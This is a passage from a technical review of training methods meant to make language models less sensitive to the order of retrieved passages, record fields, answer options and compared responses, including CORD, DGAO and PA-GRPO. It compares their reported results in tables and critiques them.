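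For each training question, CORD then chooses the partial or the full shuffle, whichever leads the model to give the correct answer a higher probability, and applies the penalty between that version and the ranked order. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the correct one has a probability of 0.8 in the ranked order, 0.7 after the partial shuffle and 0.4 after the full shuffle. CORD chooses the partial shuffle, for which the divergence from the ranked order is 0.007 nats, compared with 0.086 for the full shuffle. At $\lambda = 10$, the penalty is 0.07 instead of 0.86, so it puts much less pressure on the model to give up what it gained from the ranking.

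If the order makes little difference, the model assigns the correct answer similar probabilities under both shuffles, and CORD often selects the full shuffle. Lee and colleagues observed this pattern, with CORD selecting the partial shuffle much more often on a dataset with a reliable ranking than on one where the order meant little.

They call the chosen version the teacher, a looser use of the word than usual. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and their formula holds neither prediction fixed, so the ranked prediction can move towards the shuffled one as well as the reverse. Choosing the teacher also requires a correct answer for each training question, which rules out unlabelled data.

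CORD selects the easier of two orders for the penalty, which is almost the opposite of PEARL's search for the order with the highest loss. This protects a useful ranking, but the penalty applies less often to the orders on which the model does worst. A model trained this way might still fail if the ranker puts the only relevant passage near the bottom.

The best value of $\alpha$ may differ between questions, so Lee and colleagues also propose setting it from the search system's relevance scores. The rule finds the largest drop between neighbouring scores, keeps the passages above the drop in order, and shuffles those below it. If there are $n$ passages and the largest drop comes after rank $\hat\imath$, then $\alpha = 1 - \hat\imath/n$.

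Suppose ten passages have the scores 0.95, 0.91, 0.62, 0.60, 0.57, 0.55, 0.52, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.45. The largest drop, 0.29, comes after rank 2, so $\alpha = 1 - 2/10 = 0.8$. The first two passages keep their places and the other eight can take any of 40,320 orders.

The rule works poorly when the last passage scores much lower than the others. If the final score in this list were 0.10, the largest drop would come after rank 9 and $\alpha$ would be 0.1. Only one passage would be left to shuffle, so the order would not change.

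### Results on five test sets

Lee and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Phi-3 3B, a small openly available model from Microsoft, for five passes through the data, with $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

Their example of a trusted ranking is MS MARCO, a collection of Bing users' questions with passages ranked by a large commercial search system. They mainly contrast it with a "multi-needle" set, in which another language model wrote the questions from news texts and most passages in each prompt are irrelevant. They also made an unanswerable version by removing the passage that contains the answer, so the correct response is to admit not knowing. The other two sets are HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one passage, and NaturalQuestions, which comes from Google searches.

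The table shows the main results. "Plain consistency" uses the penalty with full shuffles, and Lee and colleagues report results for it on only two sets. "Shuffled augmentation" trains on the ranked and reordered versions without the penalty.

| Test set and measure | No fine-tuning | Plain consistency | Shuffled augmentation | CORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, ROUGE-L | 41.34 | 36.87 | 44.52 | 44.74 |
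| HotpotQA, exact match | 42.86 | not reported | 58.62 | 63.55 |
| NaturalQuestions, accuracy | 52.18 | not reported | 55.60 | 58.55 |
| Multi-needle, F1 | 56.52 | 57.87 | 56.25 | 58.71 |
| Multi-needle, unanswerable, accuracy | 54.82 | not reported | 95.78 | 98.83 |

The plain consistency penalty left the model 4.5 points worse on MS MARCO than it had been before any fine-tuning, but improved the score on the multi-needle set by 1.4 points. CORD did better than both the original model and plain consistency on each set.

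Lee and colleagues say that the penalty harms performance on MS MARCO because the model unlearns the value of the ranking. The result for shuffled augmentation makes this explanation less certain. Training on labelled shuffles also encourages the model to disregard rank, but it scored 44.52, compared with 41.81 for fine-tuning on the ranked order alone. Part of this gain may come from having two versions of every question. Still, if the ranking were as valuable as the explanation requires, we would expect shuffling to cause some loss.

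The penalty may also be too strong at $\lambda = 10$ for plain consistency on this dataset. Lee and colleagues left the search for the best $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ to future work. Testing each trained model with both ranked and shuffled passages would help to separate the explanations. A model that had stopped using the ranking should score about the same on both, so a much better score on the ranked passages would mean the damage came from something else.

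The comparison with shuffled augmentation is the fairest measure of what CORD's penalty adds. On MS MARCO, the two methods differ by only 0.22 points of ROUGE-L. Both scored 57.28 when GPT-4 graded the answers. Limiting the shuffle removed the harm the penalty had done, but the penalty still gave almost no benefit where the ranking was trusted.

CORD had a clearer advantage elsewhere, gaining 4.9 points on HotpotQA, 3.0 on NaturalQuestions, 2.5 on the multi-needle set and 3.1 on its unanswerable version. Some of this may come from wording that better matches the reference answers, since HotpotQA's exact-match score gives no credit for a correct answer in a different form. When GPT-4 graded the answers instead, the advantage shrank to 2.0 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on NaturalQuestions.

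The passages in the multi-needle comparison had no meaningful ranking, so Lee and colleagues created one with a separate reranker and used it in CORD in place of the random shuffle. CORD's 0.8-point lead over plain consistency could therefore come from the reranker's information rather than the method for choosing orders.

They tested the score-gap rule only on this set, using the reranker's scores. The average $\alpha$ was 0.8, and F1 rose from 58.71 to 59.16. Accuracy on unanswerable questions stayed at 98.83%. A 0.45-point gain with no margin of error is weak support for the rule, especially since the set was chosen as a case where rank means little. The rule could matter more on MS MARCO.

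All these results come from one small model, and they are the same in the 2024 preprint of *CORD* and the conference paper. A larger model might be better at identifying relevant passages without the ranking, which would make the ranking less valuable and plain consistency regularisation less harmful.

The most important omission is an agreement rate. Lee and colleagues measured answer quality but not how often answers changed when the passages moved, so the experiments do not show how much order sensitivity CORD removed. Chu and colleagues report both agreement and accuracy for their reinforcement learning method, and *Stable-RAG* (2026), a later method for retrieved passages, gives scores for the original order and a shuffled one.

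CORD is meant to let the model respond to the top of the ranking, so a single agreement rate over full shuffles would not suit it well. Two separate rates would be more informative: one for shuffles of the lower-ranked passages, which should not change the answer, and one for shuffles of the whole list.

### Giving the model the scores

The conflict arises because the prompt conveys the search system's judgement only through the order. If the model also receives each passage's relevance score, $S$, the condition becomes

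$$P(Y \mid X, C, S, \Pi) = P(Y \mid X, C, S)$$

This always holds when the ranking only sorts the passages by score, because the order then adds no information beyond the scores. In the bridge example, a model given the scores could ignore the order and still be right 80% of the time.

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, developed a method of this kind. They divide each passage's score by the highest score in the list, so the best passage gets 1, and also assign 1 to the question and the instructions. These numbers then multiply the attention scores inside the model:

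$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{S_{\text{norm}} \cdot QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, the keys and the contents that attention averages. If two tokens from different passages have an attention score of 2, and their passages have relevance scores of 1 and 0.5, the adjusted attention scores are 2 and 1. Considering just these two, the token from the better passage receives 73% of the weight. But attention scores can be negative, and multiplying −2 by 0.5 gives −1, which increases the weight. In that case the token from the less relevant passage receives the 73%. The formula alone therefore does not guarantee more attention to better passages, and the model has to learn to use the scores during fine-tuning.

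Mo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with ten passages per question and compared three orders for the training passages. For testing, they replaced the lower half of each list with less relevant or irrelevant passages. The table shows F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Order in training | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
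| Ranked | 35.4 | 52.6 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 22.1 |
| Reversed | 36.4 | 53.7 | 21.5 | 27.9 | 23.0 |
| Shuffled | 37.4 | 54.6 | 24.6 | 28.4 | 23.3 |

Shuffling gave the best result on all five sets, with an average gain of 3.6 points over the ranked order. The condition predicts this for a model that already has the scores. However, Mo and colleagues did not run the same comparison without the scores, and shuffling also improved on the ranked order for MS MARCO in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so the gain may have little to do with the scores. Mo and colleagues also did not combine the scores with a consistency penalty or compare their method with CORD.

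They did find that the sizes of the scores matter. Performance dropped sharply when they replaced the scores with values that depended only on rank and fell by about 39% from each passage to the next. The tenth passage then counted about 1% as much as the first, even if the search system had given the two almost equal relevance scores.

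## Shuffled training data without a penalty

Shuffled augmentation is the simplest training defence, since it needs no extra loss term and no search for difficult orders. It completely removes order sensitivity in a linear model trained on every order of its data. Results in large networks are mixed. Shuffling almost eliminated order sensitivity in one search system, but it reduced one model's correct answers on a mathematics test by more than a third.

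### Records with labelled fields

The search system covers development statistics, such as the number of mobile-broadband subscriptions in each country. A record with labelled fields describes each statistic, and an embedding model turns the record into a vector so that users can search for it. Developers first have to write the fields as one string, in some order.

Solatorio, Dupriez and Macalaba (2026), in *Field Order Should Not Matter*, fine-tuned embedding models on a catalogue of nearly 10,000 such records, using queries a language model had written in 15 languages. After ordinary fine-tuning, rebuilding the index with the fields in a different order lowered search quality by 7.4 points of nDCG@10 (here on a scale of 0 to 100). They found that the model was relying on a field's position rather than its label.

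Their remedy, about two lines of code, writes a record's fields in a new random order and leaves some of them out each time the record comes up in training. This cut the loss from reordering to 0.2 points, with a negligible drop in accuracy when the order stayed the same. The omission rate for one released model, ai4data's *devdata-search-minilm-l6-cgist*, is 15%, according to its description. Leaving fields out also moves the remaining ones to new positions, so the 0.2 figure reflects both shuffling and omission.

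Labelled fields are an easy case for shuffling. A label such as "name:" identifies a field wherever it appears, so the model can rely on the label, which is a better cue than position. Passages and worked examples usually have no such labels.

Shuffling fields can also improve accuracy. In *MoMaTune*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on records of numerical measurements, then asked them to fill in a hidden value. They trained one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model with the fields in a fixed order and another with the fields shuffled. The fixed-order copy came within 10% of the true value in 47.9% of its answers, and the one trained on shuffled fields did so in 61.3%. Both copies received the same number of training updates, so the gain does not come from longer training.

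Lyu and colleagues then added a consistency penalty, which pulled the vectors for two versions of the same record closer together. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score for predicting a target from a complete record was 0.736 with a fixed field order and 0.753 with shuffled fields, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, each training step ran the model three times instead of once.

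The penalty helped when half the fields were missing, raising the score on a yes-or-no prediction from 0.719 to 0.758, where 0.5 is chance. But it lowered that score from 0.584 to 0.533 in a variant where the two versions contained different fields. Each version held evidence that the other lacked, and the penalty discouraged the model from keeping it.

### Where the evidence stands in the training data

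Shuffling works by breaking the link between an item's position and its usefulness. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, created such links on purpose to see how strongly they affect a model. They had a language model write questions about Wikipedia articles, each answerable from only the first, middle or last third of the text. They fine-tuned eight models to find the right article for a question, training each model separately on about 41,000 questions about beginnings, middles, ends, or an even mix of the three.

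All eight models came to favour the position that their training data emphasised. They included models with and without a causal mask, and one with no position encoding. When the answer was near the start of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training that emphasised beginnings and 0.415 after training that emphasised ends. When the answer was late in the passage, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. A network's design lets position affect its output, but in these experiments the fine-tuning data largely determined which position it favoured.

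The even mix greatly reduced the bias. Yu and colleagues measure sensitivity as the relative drop from a model's best position to its worst. For Qwen3-0.6B, this was 41% after training on ends and 7% after training on the mix. They report reductions of 56–87% across models, but these compare the mix with the most sensitive of the three skewed versions. Compared with the least sensitive one, the reduction on their short-passage test is 39–76%. The mix also gave the best average search quality for five of the eight models and was at most 0.007 behind for the others.

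When position is informative, as in a trusted ranking, models trained on balanced data can score lower than models trained on skewed data, because balancing removes a useful cue. In two standard test sets, FEVER and HotpotQA, the evidence tends to come early in a document. Averaged over the eight models, training on beginnings scored 0.491 on FEVER and 0.338 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.357 and 0.284 for the even mix. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the even mix scored higher, at 0.393 compared with 0.351.

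### Shuffled answer options

Balancing the position of the correct answer option may not be enough, because the order of the wrong options matters too. Zong and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B answered 27.3% of MMLU questions correctly under all four rotations of the options, but only 6.2% under all 24 orders. Some of that difference comes from having 24 chances to fail instead of four. But the rotations already put the correct option in every position, so the rest must come from the order of the wrong options.

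They therefore fine-tuned the model on every order of the options. They trained a comparison model on the same questions with the options in their original order only. Both models made one pass through their training data, which came from either ARC-Challenge (science questions) or MedMCQA (medical exam questions). In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy in the original order and the second is worst-order accuracy.

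| Fine-tuning data | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% / 8.0% | 38.0% / 1.6% |
| Original order | 51.4% / 15.0% | 45.0% / 14.4% |
| All orders | 67.6% / 47.7% | 46.8% / 26.1% |

Training on all orders tripled worst-order accuracy on ARC-Challenge compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and nearly doubled it on MedMCQA. On both, accuracy was still about 20 points lower in the worst order than in the original order. The model had trained on all 24 arrangements of each four-option question, so missing orders cannot explain the gap. The model had learned to handle reordering on the training questions, but this did not fully generalise to new ones.

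The training set with all orders also has 24 times as many examples as the other, which probably explains part of the 16-point gain in original-order accuracy on ARC-Challenge. The MedMCQA result is better evidence that shuffling itself helps, because original-order accuracy rose by less than 2 points while worst-order accuracy rose by nearly 12.

### When eight copies lower accuracy

Chu and colleagues found that extra copies can do harm. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with training on eight shuffled copies of each example, which they call position-aware fine-tuning. The name comes from *Position-Aware Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning Approach for Reducing Positional Bias in LLMs* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), whose method shuffles the items in the prompt and adds a small trainable module that gives the model information about each item's position. Chu and colleagues used only the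 shuffling, so their results do not test the full method.

They trained three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on five tasks, with 2,000 questions per task. The prompts contained four worked examples for the two mathematics tasks (GSM8K and CM17K), 16 labelled excerpts for the film review task (SST2), and five documents, only one of them relevant, for the two tasks with retrieved text (SQuAD v2 and SearchQA). They tested every question with its examples, excerpts or documents in eight random orders.

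Besides accuracy and agreement, they report an "overconfidence rate", the share of orders on which a model gives its most common wrong answer, averaged over questions. This is looser than the consistently-wrong rate, because a question answered wrongly on one of eight orders counts as one eighth rather than zero.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning (left of each arrow) with eight shuffled copies (right) on a selection of the tasks.

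| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Agreement rate (%) | Overconfidence rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 22.85 → 14.36 | 56.78 → 58.00 | 37.56 → 46.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SQuAD v2 | 73.73 → 58.11 | 88.98 → 82.62 | 18.54 → 29.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SearchQA | 58.72 → 56.34 | 81.21 → 86.45 | 25.88 → 33.49 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CM17K | 11.39 → 9.54 | 59.32 → 70.18 | 49.26 → 52.84 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, GSM8K | 42.53 → 33.81 | 67.50 → 67.97 | 28.52 → 36.99 |
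| Qwen-2.5-3B, SearchQA | 68.49 → 69.62 | 85.54 → 90.91 | 20.64 → 24.10 |

Agreement rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell in 14, and the overconfidence rate rose in all 15. Larger models did no better. Qwen-2.5-14B lost 8.5 points of accuracy on GSM8K, about as much as the 3B version.

Much of the agreement on GSM8K was agreement on wrong answers. After training on shuffled copies, Llama's correct answers can account for at most 14.4 of its 58.0 points of agreement, so at least 43.6 must come from questions where its most common answer was wrong. The corresponding minimum with ordinary fine-tuning was 33.9. The model trained on shuffled copies got one test question, about the number of hamsters and guinea pigs in a pet shop, wrong in all eight orders.

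The overconfidence rate tends to rise whenever accuracy falls, because there are more wrong answers to count. Dividing it by the total error rate gives a better idea of whether the mistakes became more uniform. On GSM8K, Llama's most common wrong answers made up 49% of its errors with ordinary fine-tuning and 55% with shuffled copies. On SQuAD v2 the share hardly moved, from 71% to 70%, so there the model mostly just made more mistakes. (Small differences in this measure deserve little weight. On film reviews, Qwen's reported overconfidence rate of 6.9% exceeds its total error rate of 6.5%, which should be impossible.)

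Shuffling improved accuracy only for Qwen on SearchQA, where accuracy rose by 1.1 points and agreement by 5.4. Even in this case, Qwen's errors became more uniform, with the share that went to the most common wrong answer rising from 66% to 79%. Chu and colleagues do not explain the exception. The task alone cannot account for it, because Llama and Gemma lost accuracy on SearchQA.

### Repetition as an explanation

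Chu and colleagues suggest that the models give consistently wrong answers "in pursuit of response consistency". This explanation does not fit the loss they used, because it has no term for agreement between shuffled copies of an example, and a wrong answer raises the label loss on every copy.

Their appendix suggests, more plausibly, that the model memorises the repeated answers and loses some of its general ability. The training settings support this. Both versions used three passes over the data and eight examples per update. Ordinary fine-tuning on 2,000 examples took 750 updates and used each answer three times. The shuffled version had 16,000 examples, so it took 6,000 updates and used each answer 24 times. Training could also change every weight in the model, unlike with LoRA.

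Results on longer prompts also suggest general damage rather than a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. When Chu and colleagues tested Llama on SQuAD v2 with 32 documents, accuracy was 60.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.5% after training on shuffled copies. Agreement also fell, from 77.2% to 61.9%, whereas a trade-off should at least have preserved it.

Chu and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effect of shuffling from that of repetition. They could have separated the two by training on eight identical copies of each example or by stopping the shuffled run after 750 updates, but they report neither. When Lyu and colleagues held the number of updates equal, shuffling improved accuracy. Solatorio and colleagues also avoided the problem by drawing a new random order in each pass, which adds variety without using each answer more often.

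A penalty might not have prevented the damage, because it has almost no effect once a model has memorised its training answers in every order.

### DGAO and its results

Chu and colleagues' own method is dual group advantage optimisation (DGAO), which uses the reinforcement learning signal described earlier. They describe it as the first use of reinforcement learning to reduce order sensitivity, though Permutation-Aware GRPO came before it. DGAO starts with ordinary supervised training on half of the 16,000 shuffled examples, then uses the other half for reinforcement learning.

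The training signal for each answer is a weighted sum of a group advantage, $\bar R - b$, and an individual advantage, $R - \bar R$, with weight $\alpha$ on the first. Here $R$ is the answer's reward, $\bar R$ is the average reward over the question's $N = 8$ orders, and $b$ is the batch average. The program rescales the sums to have a standard deviation of 1 across the batch. Training then makes answers with positive sums more likely and those with negative sums less likely.

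The method also limits how far the model changes, by capping the size of each update and by adding a KL penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. This penalty does not compare different orders.

DGAO was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 combinations of model and task, and had a higher agreement rate in 14. The accuracy gains were 3.4 to 3.8 points on SearchQA, less than 0.4 points on GSM8K and less than 2 points on the other tasks. Training on shuffled copies gave higher agreement than DGAO in nine of the 15 cases, but always with lower accuracy.

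The next table shows how several alternatives performed with Llama-3.2-3B on SearchQA. The last four rows are DGAO with different values of $\alpha$.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement rate (%) | Overconfidence rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.7 | 81.2 | 25.9 |
| Instruction to disregard order | 58.4 | 81.1 | 26.2 |
| Searching for a good order (DEmO) | 59.3 | 81.9 | 25.6 |
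| Relevant document always first | 62.5 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Eight shuffled copies | 56.3 | 86.5 | 33.5 |
| DGAO, α = 0 | 62.0 | 80.3 | 25.5 |
| DGAO, α = 0.5 (default) | 62.5 | 84.7 | 25.4 |
| DGAO, α = 0.8 | 59.8 | 87.5 | 26.4 |
| DGAO, α = 1 | 57.8 | 80.4 | 26.2 |

Putting the relevant document first worked as well as DGAO and gave higher agreement, but it requires knowing which document is relevant. Instructing the model to disregard order had almost no effect. Without the group advantage ($\alpha = 0$), DGAO still achieved most of its accuracy gain, but not its gain in agreement.

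DGAO also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on long prompts, scoring 63.9% compared with 60.6% on SQuAD v2 with 32 documents. Its transfer to new tasks is less certain, because Chu and colleagues measured it by dividing agreement by accuracy. A model that became less accurate but no more consistent would therefore appear to improve.

Chu and colleagues also compared DGAO with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. On SQuAD v2, Llama's accuracy was 73.0% with PPO, 73.1% with GRPO and 75.4% with DGAO. PPO and GRPO slightly lowered agreement, and Chu and colleagues conclude from this that traditional reinforcement learning cannot improve order stability. But they do not state whether PPO and GRPO started from the same supervised model and used the same shuffled prompts as DGAO. A mismatch in either could explain the difference.

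### What the default setting rewards

Collecting the terms of the weighted sum shows how much each answer's credit depends on the other orders:

$$A = (1-\alpha)\,R + (2\alpha - 1)\,\bar R - \alpha b$$

At the default of $\alpha = 0.5$, the factor $2\alpha - 1$ is zero, so the cancellation described earlier leaves no separate stability term.

In an example batch of two questions, the model gets the first right in seven of its eight orders and the second right in only one, so $b = 0.5$. The table gives the credit for each answer before rescaling.

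| α | First question, right answer | First question, wrong answer | Second question, right answer | Second question, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.325 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, a right answer gets more credit if the other orders also succeed. Although this resembles a reward for stability, at $\alpha = 0.8$ the one wrong answer to the first question gets positive credit and the one right answer to the second gets negative credit. At $\alpha = 1$, right and wrong answers to the same question get the same credit.

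Over many samples, even this apparent reward for stability averages out. The model samples its eight answers separately, so its success on the other seven has no bearing on whether this particular answer was a good one. Let $\pi(y_i)$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $y_i$ under order $i$, and let $R_i$ be that answer's reward. Then, averaging over samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar R\;\nabla \log \pi(y_i)\big] = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_i\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i)\big]$$

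where $\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$ is the change in weights that makes the answer more likely. The rewards for the other orders contribute only noise, and what is left is the answer's own share of the average, one-eighth. Apart from the effects of rescaling and capping the updates, every value of $\alpha$ therefore pushes the model towards the same goal, average correctness over orders. At $\alpha = 1$, the useful part of the signal is weak compared with the noise, which fits the poor result in that row of the SearchQA table.

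Agreement did rise with $\alpha$, from 80.3% at 0 to 87.5% at 0.8, but it was only 80.4% at 1, where it should have been highest if the group advantage were working as a reward for stability. The initial rise more likely comes from questions that the model already gets right in all eight orders. These contribute nothing to training at $\alpha = 0$, but at 0.5 they reinforce the correct answers, which could make the model more confident in them and so less likely to change them when the order changes.

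Because of the cancellation, DGAO does not reward consistency at its default setting. This undermines Chu and colleagues' explanation of why it works. They argue that DGAO explicitly rewards consistency, and that shuffled augmentation and ordinary reinforcement learning fall short because they do not. At its default setting, DGAO is the reinforcement learning counterpart of shuffled augmentation, since it trains the model to answer randomly ordered prompts correctly and encourages agreement across orderings only indirectly.

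Its advantage over eight shuffled copies must then have another source. DGAO uses half as many examples in supervised training, so it repeats the reference answers less. The model then learns from its own answers, and the KL penalty limits how far it can drift. Any of these could protect abilities that repeated supervised training weakens. Chu and colleagues do not report the model's score after the supervised stage alone, which would show how much the reinforcement learning added.

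## Answer options and pairwise judgments: rewarding agreement

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* proposes PA-GRPO, which rewards a model during training when its answer matches the answers it gives under other orders. DGAO, at its default setting, gives no separate credit for this agreement. PA-GRPO covers tasks in which a model picks from a fixed list, either the options of a multiple-choice question or two responses to compare.

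Developers often use a language model as a judge to decide which of two responses to a question is better. Its verdicts can be used to rank chatbots or train other models, so any bias in them can affect those rankings and models. In one of the paper's examples, a judge compared two replies to a riddle about a healthy man who goes to the hospital every day. It chose answer A. When the researchers swapped the two replies, it chose A again, which was now the other reply.

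Such reversals are common. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed the verdicts of four judge models on 24% to 53% of pairs when the judges had to pick one. The strength of position preference varies between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports almost no position preference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong one for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's verdicts in the two orders did not match on 908 pairs. It picked the summary shown second both times on 794 of these pairs, and the one shown first both times on only one.

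Current models change some of their answers to multiple-choice questions even when the options stay in the same order. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave six language models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,700 questions in eight orders each. The models lost between 11% and 48% of their initially correct answers in at least one later order. But the share of questions on which a model changed its choice was only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher across the eight orders than when it saw the same order eight times.

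### Preference for a position or for a letter

A judge that keeps choosing A may be biased toward the first position or toward the letter itself. Swapping the items cannot separate these biases, because A still labels whichever item comes first. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) used three tests, shown here with two options.

| Test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
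| Label-only | A: Paris, B: Rome | B: Paris, A: Rome |
| Order-only | A: Paris, B: Rome | B: Rome, A: Paris |
| Ordinary swap | A: Paris, B: Rome | A: Rome, B: Paris |

Researchers disagree about which preference matters more. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, mainly blamed the letters. They measured how much a model's accuracy varies with the letter that marks the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. But removing the letters also changes the task, because the model then has to write out the option it chooses.

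Wei and colleagues found the opposite for three commercial models of the time. Reversing the order changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task. For Gemini Pro on MMLU, reversing only the letters changed 19% of answers, reversing only the order changed 32%, and the ordinary swap changed 36%. The Llama 2 models showed no clear pattern. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) described the bias of three models on legal questions as "positional first and token-dependent second". The relative effect of order and letters probably depends on the model and the task.

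Either preference can be weak or strong regardless of how often answers change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* proves that a common measure of bias, how unevenly a model picks the letters across balanced orders, equals the flip rate times how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the letters. Dividing out a model's average preference for each letter spread those answers more evenly but left the flip rate almost unchanged, whereas PA-GRPO's agreement reward targets the flips directly.

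### How PA-GRPO assigns credit

PA-GRPO builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Because it compares each reward with the group's average, it doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

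Ordinary GRPO treats each order of a question as a separate prompt. Suppose a judge is right all eight times in one order and wrong all eight times in the other. Every reward then equals the average for its own prompt, and training gets no signal from the question. PA-GRPO pools the orders:

1. It writes each multiple-choice question in five orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA. The first four are rotations, and the reversal changes which options follow each other. A pair of responses has only two orders, so it uses both.
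2. The model writes eight answers to each version, which makes 40 per question, or 16 per pair.
3. A program maps each letter back to its content. In the order BCDA, for instance, the answer "A" means the option that was originally B.
4. Each answer earns a correctness reward, $r_{\text{acc}}$, of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
5. Each answer also earns an agreement reward, $r_{\text{con}}$, of +1 if it matches the most common of the 40 answers and −1 otherwise. If two answers tie for most common, all 40 get −1. For judging, the program pairs each answer in one order with an answer in the other, and both get +1 if they agree or −1 if they differ.
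6. The total is $r = r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{con}}$, with $\lambda = 1$ by default, plus small terms for length and format. The program subtracts the average over all orders and divides by the standard deviation.

In the judge example, each right answer now earns 0 and each wrong one −2. The average is −1, so the right answers get positive credit and the wrong ones get negative credit. A shared average mostly affects how noisy training is, as with DGAO, whereas the agreement reward changes the training objective.

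The developers trained on MMLU questions and human comparisons of chatbot responses. They kept only items on which Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer when the order changed. Their ordinary GRPO models trained on the same reordered prompts with the same budget, but without the agreement reward or the shared average.

### Results on three models

The developers tested every order, two for judging and 24 for multiple choice. They defined consistency and "consistent accuracy" differently for the two tasks. For judging, consistency is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders, and consistent accuracy is worst-order accuracy. For multiple choice, consistency is the agreement rate, and consistent accuracy is the accuracy of a majority vote over the 24 orders.

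The table compares ordinary GRPO (left of each arrow) with PA-GRPO (right). MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench are judging tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Consistent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 75.7 → 77.6 | 80.6 → 88.0 | 65.4 → 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 70.9 → 71.0 | 76.9 → 82.7 | 61.5 → 62.3 |
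| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench | 86.8 → 84.4 | 86.7 → 88.9 | 80.2 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 40.4 → 42.3 | 63.2 → 72.4 | 43.8 → 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 81.0 → 81.4 | 90.6 → 91.6 | 73.7 → 74.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 61.4 → 59.4 | 74.2 → 75.2 | 45.1 → 43.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 53.2 → 54.1 | 74.3 → 75.1 | 59.9 → 61.2 |

Consistency rose in all 21 combinations of model and test. The average gain over ordinary GRPO was 3.4 points for Llama and 5.7 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.8 for Qwen3-32B, which was already fairly stable. Accuracy fell in two cases, Qwen3-8B on RewardBench and Qwen3-32B on JudgeBench.

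The JudgeBench loss is the more worrying one, because the larger model became more consistent and less often right. With only two possible verdicts, subtracting consistent accuracy from consistency gives the consistently-wrong rate, which rose from 29.1% to 31.8%. (Some of the reported accuracies on this test cannot be correct. A model with the PA-GRPO scores for consistency and consistent accuracy could average at most 55.8%, not 59.4%.)

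The largest gain in the table is 12.9 points of consistent accuracy, for Qwen3-8B on GPQA. It would mostly benefit someone who asks each question in all 24 orders and takes a vote. Asking once gives an average accuracy of 42.3%, 1.9 points better than with ordinary GRPO.

Much of the improvement over the untrained models came from reasoning before answering and from ordinary GRPO training. On MT-Bench, untrained Llama's consistency was 25.2% when it answered directly and 68.2% when it reasoned first. The fairer baseline for PA-GRPO's 88.0% is 68.2%, because both were measured with reasoning. Ordinary GRPO on reordered prompts reached 80.6%. However, the PA-GRPO model does not depend on reasoning at test time, since it still scored 85.5% when it answered directly.

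### What the agreement reward adds

The developers also added the agreement reward to ordinary GRPO without the shared average. For Llama on MT-Bench, consistency rose from 80.6% to 83.1% and accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.2%. Consistency rose on all seven tests, by 1.1 points on average, and accuracy fell on five.

On the judging tests, the same subtraction as before shows where the added agreement went. The table gives changes in percentage points.

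| Judging test | Consistency | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | +2.5 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| JudgeBench | +0.4 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| PreferenceBench | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| RewardBench | +2.1 | +0.4 | +1.7 |

Nearly half of the added agreement was on the wrong response. The differences are small, and although the developers averaged three runs, they give no margins of error.

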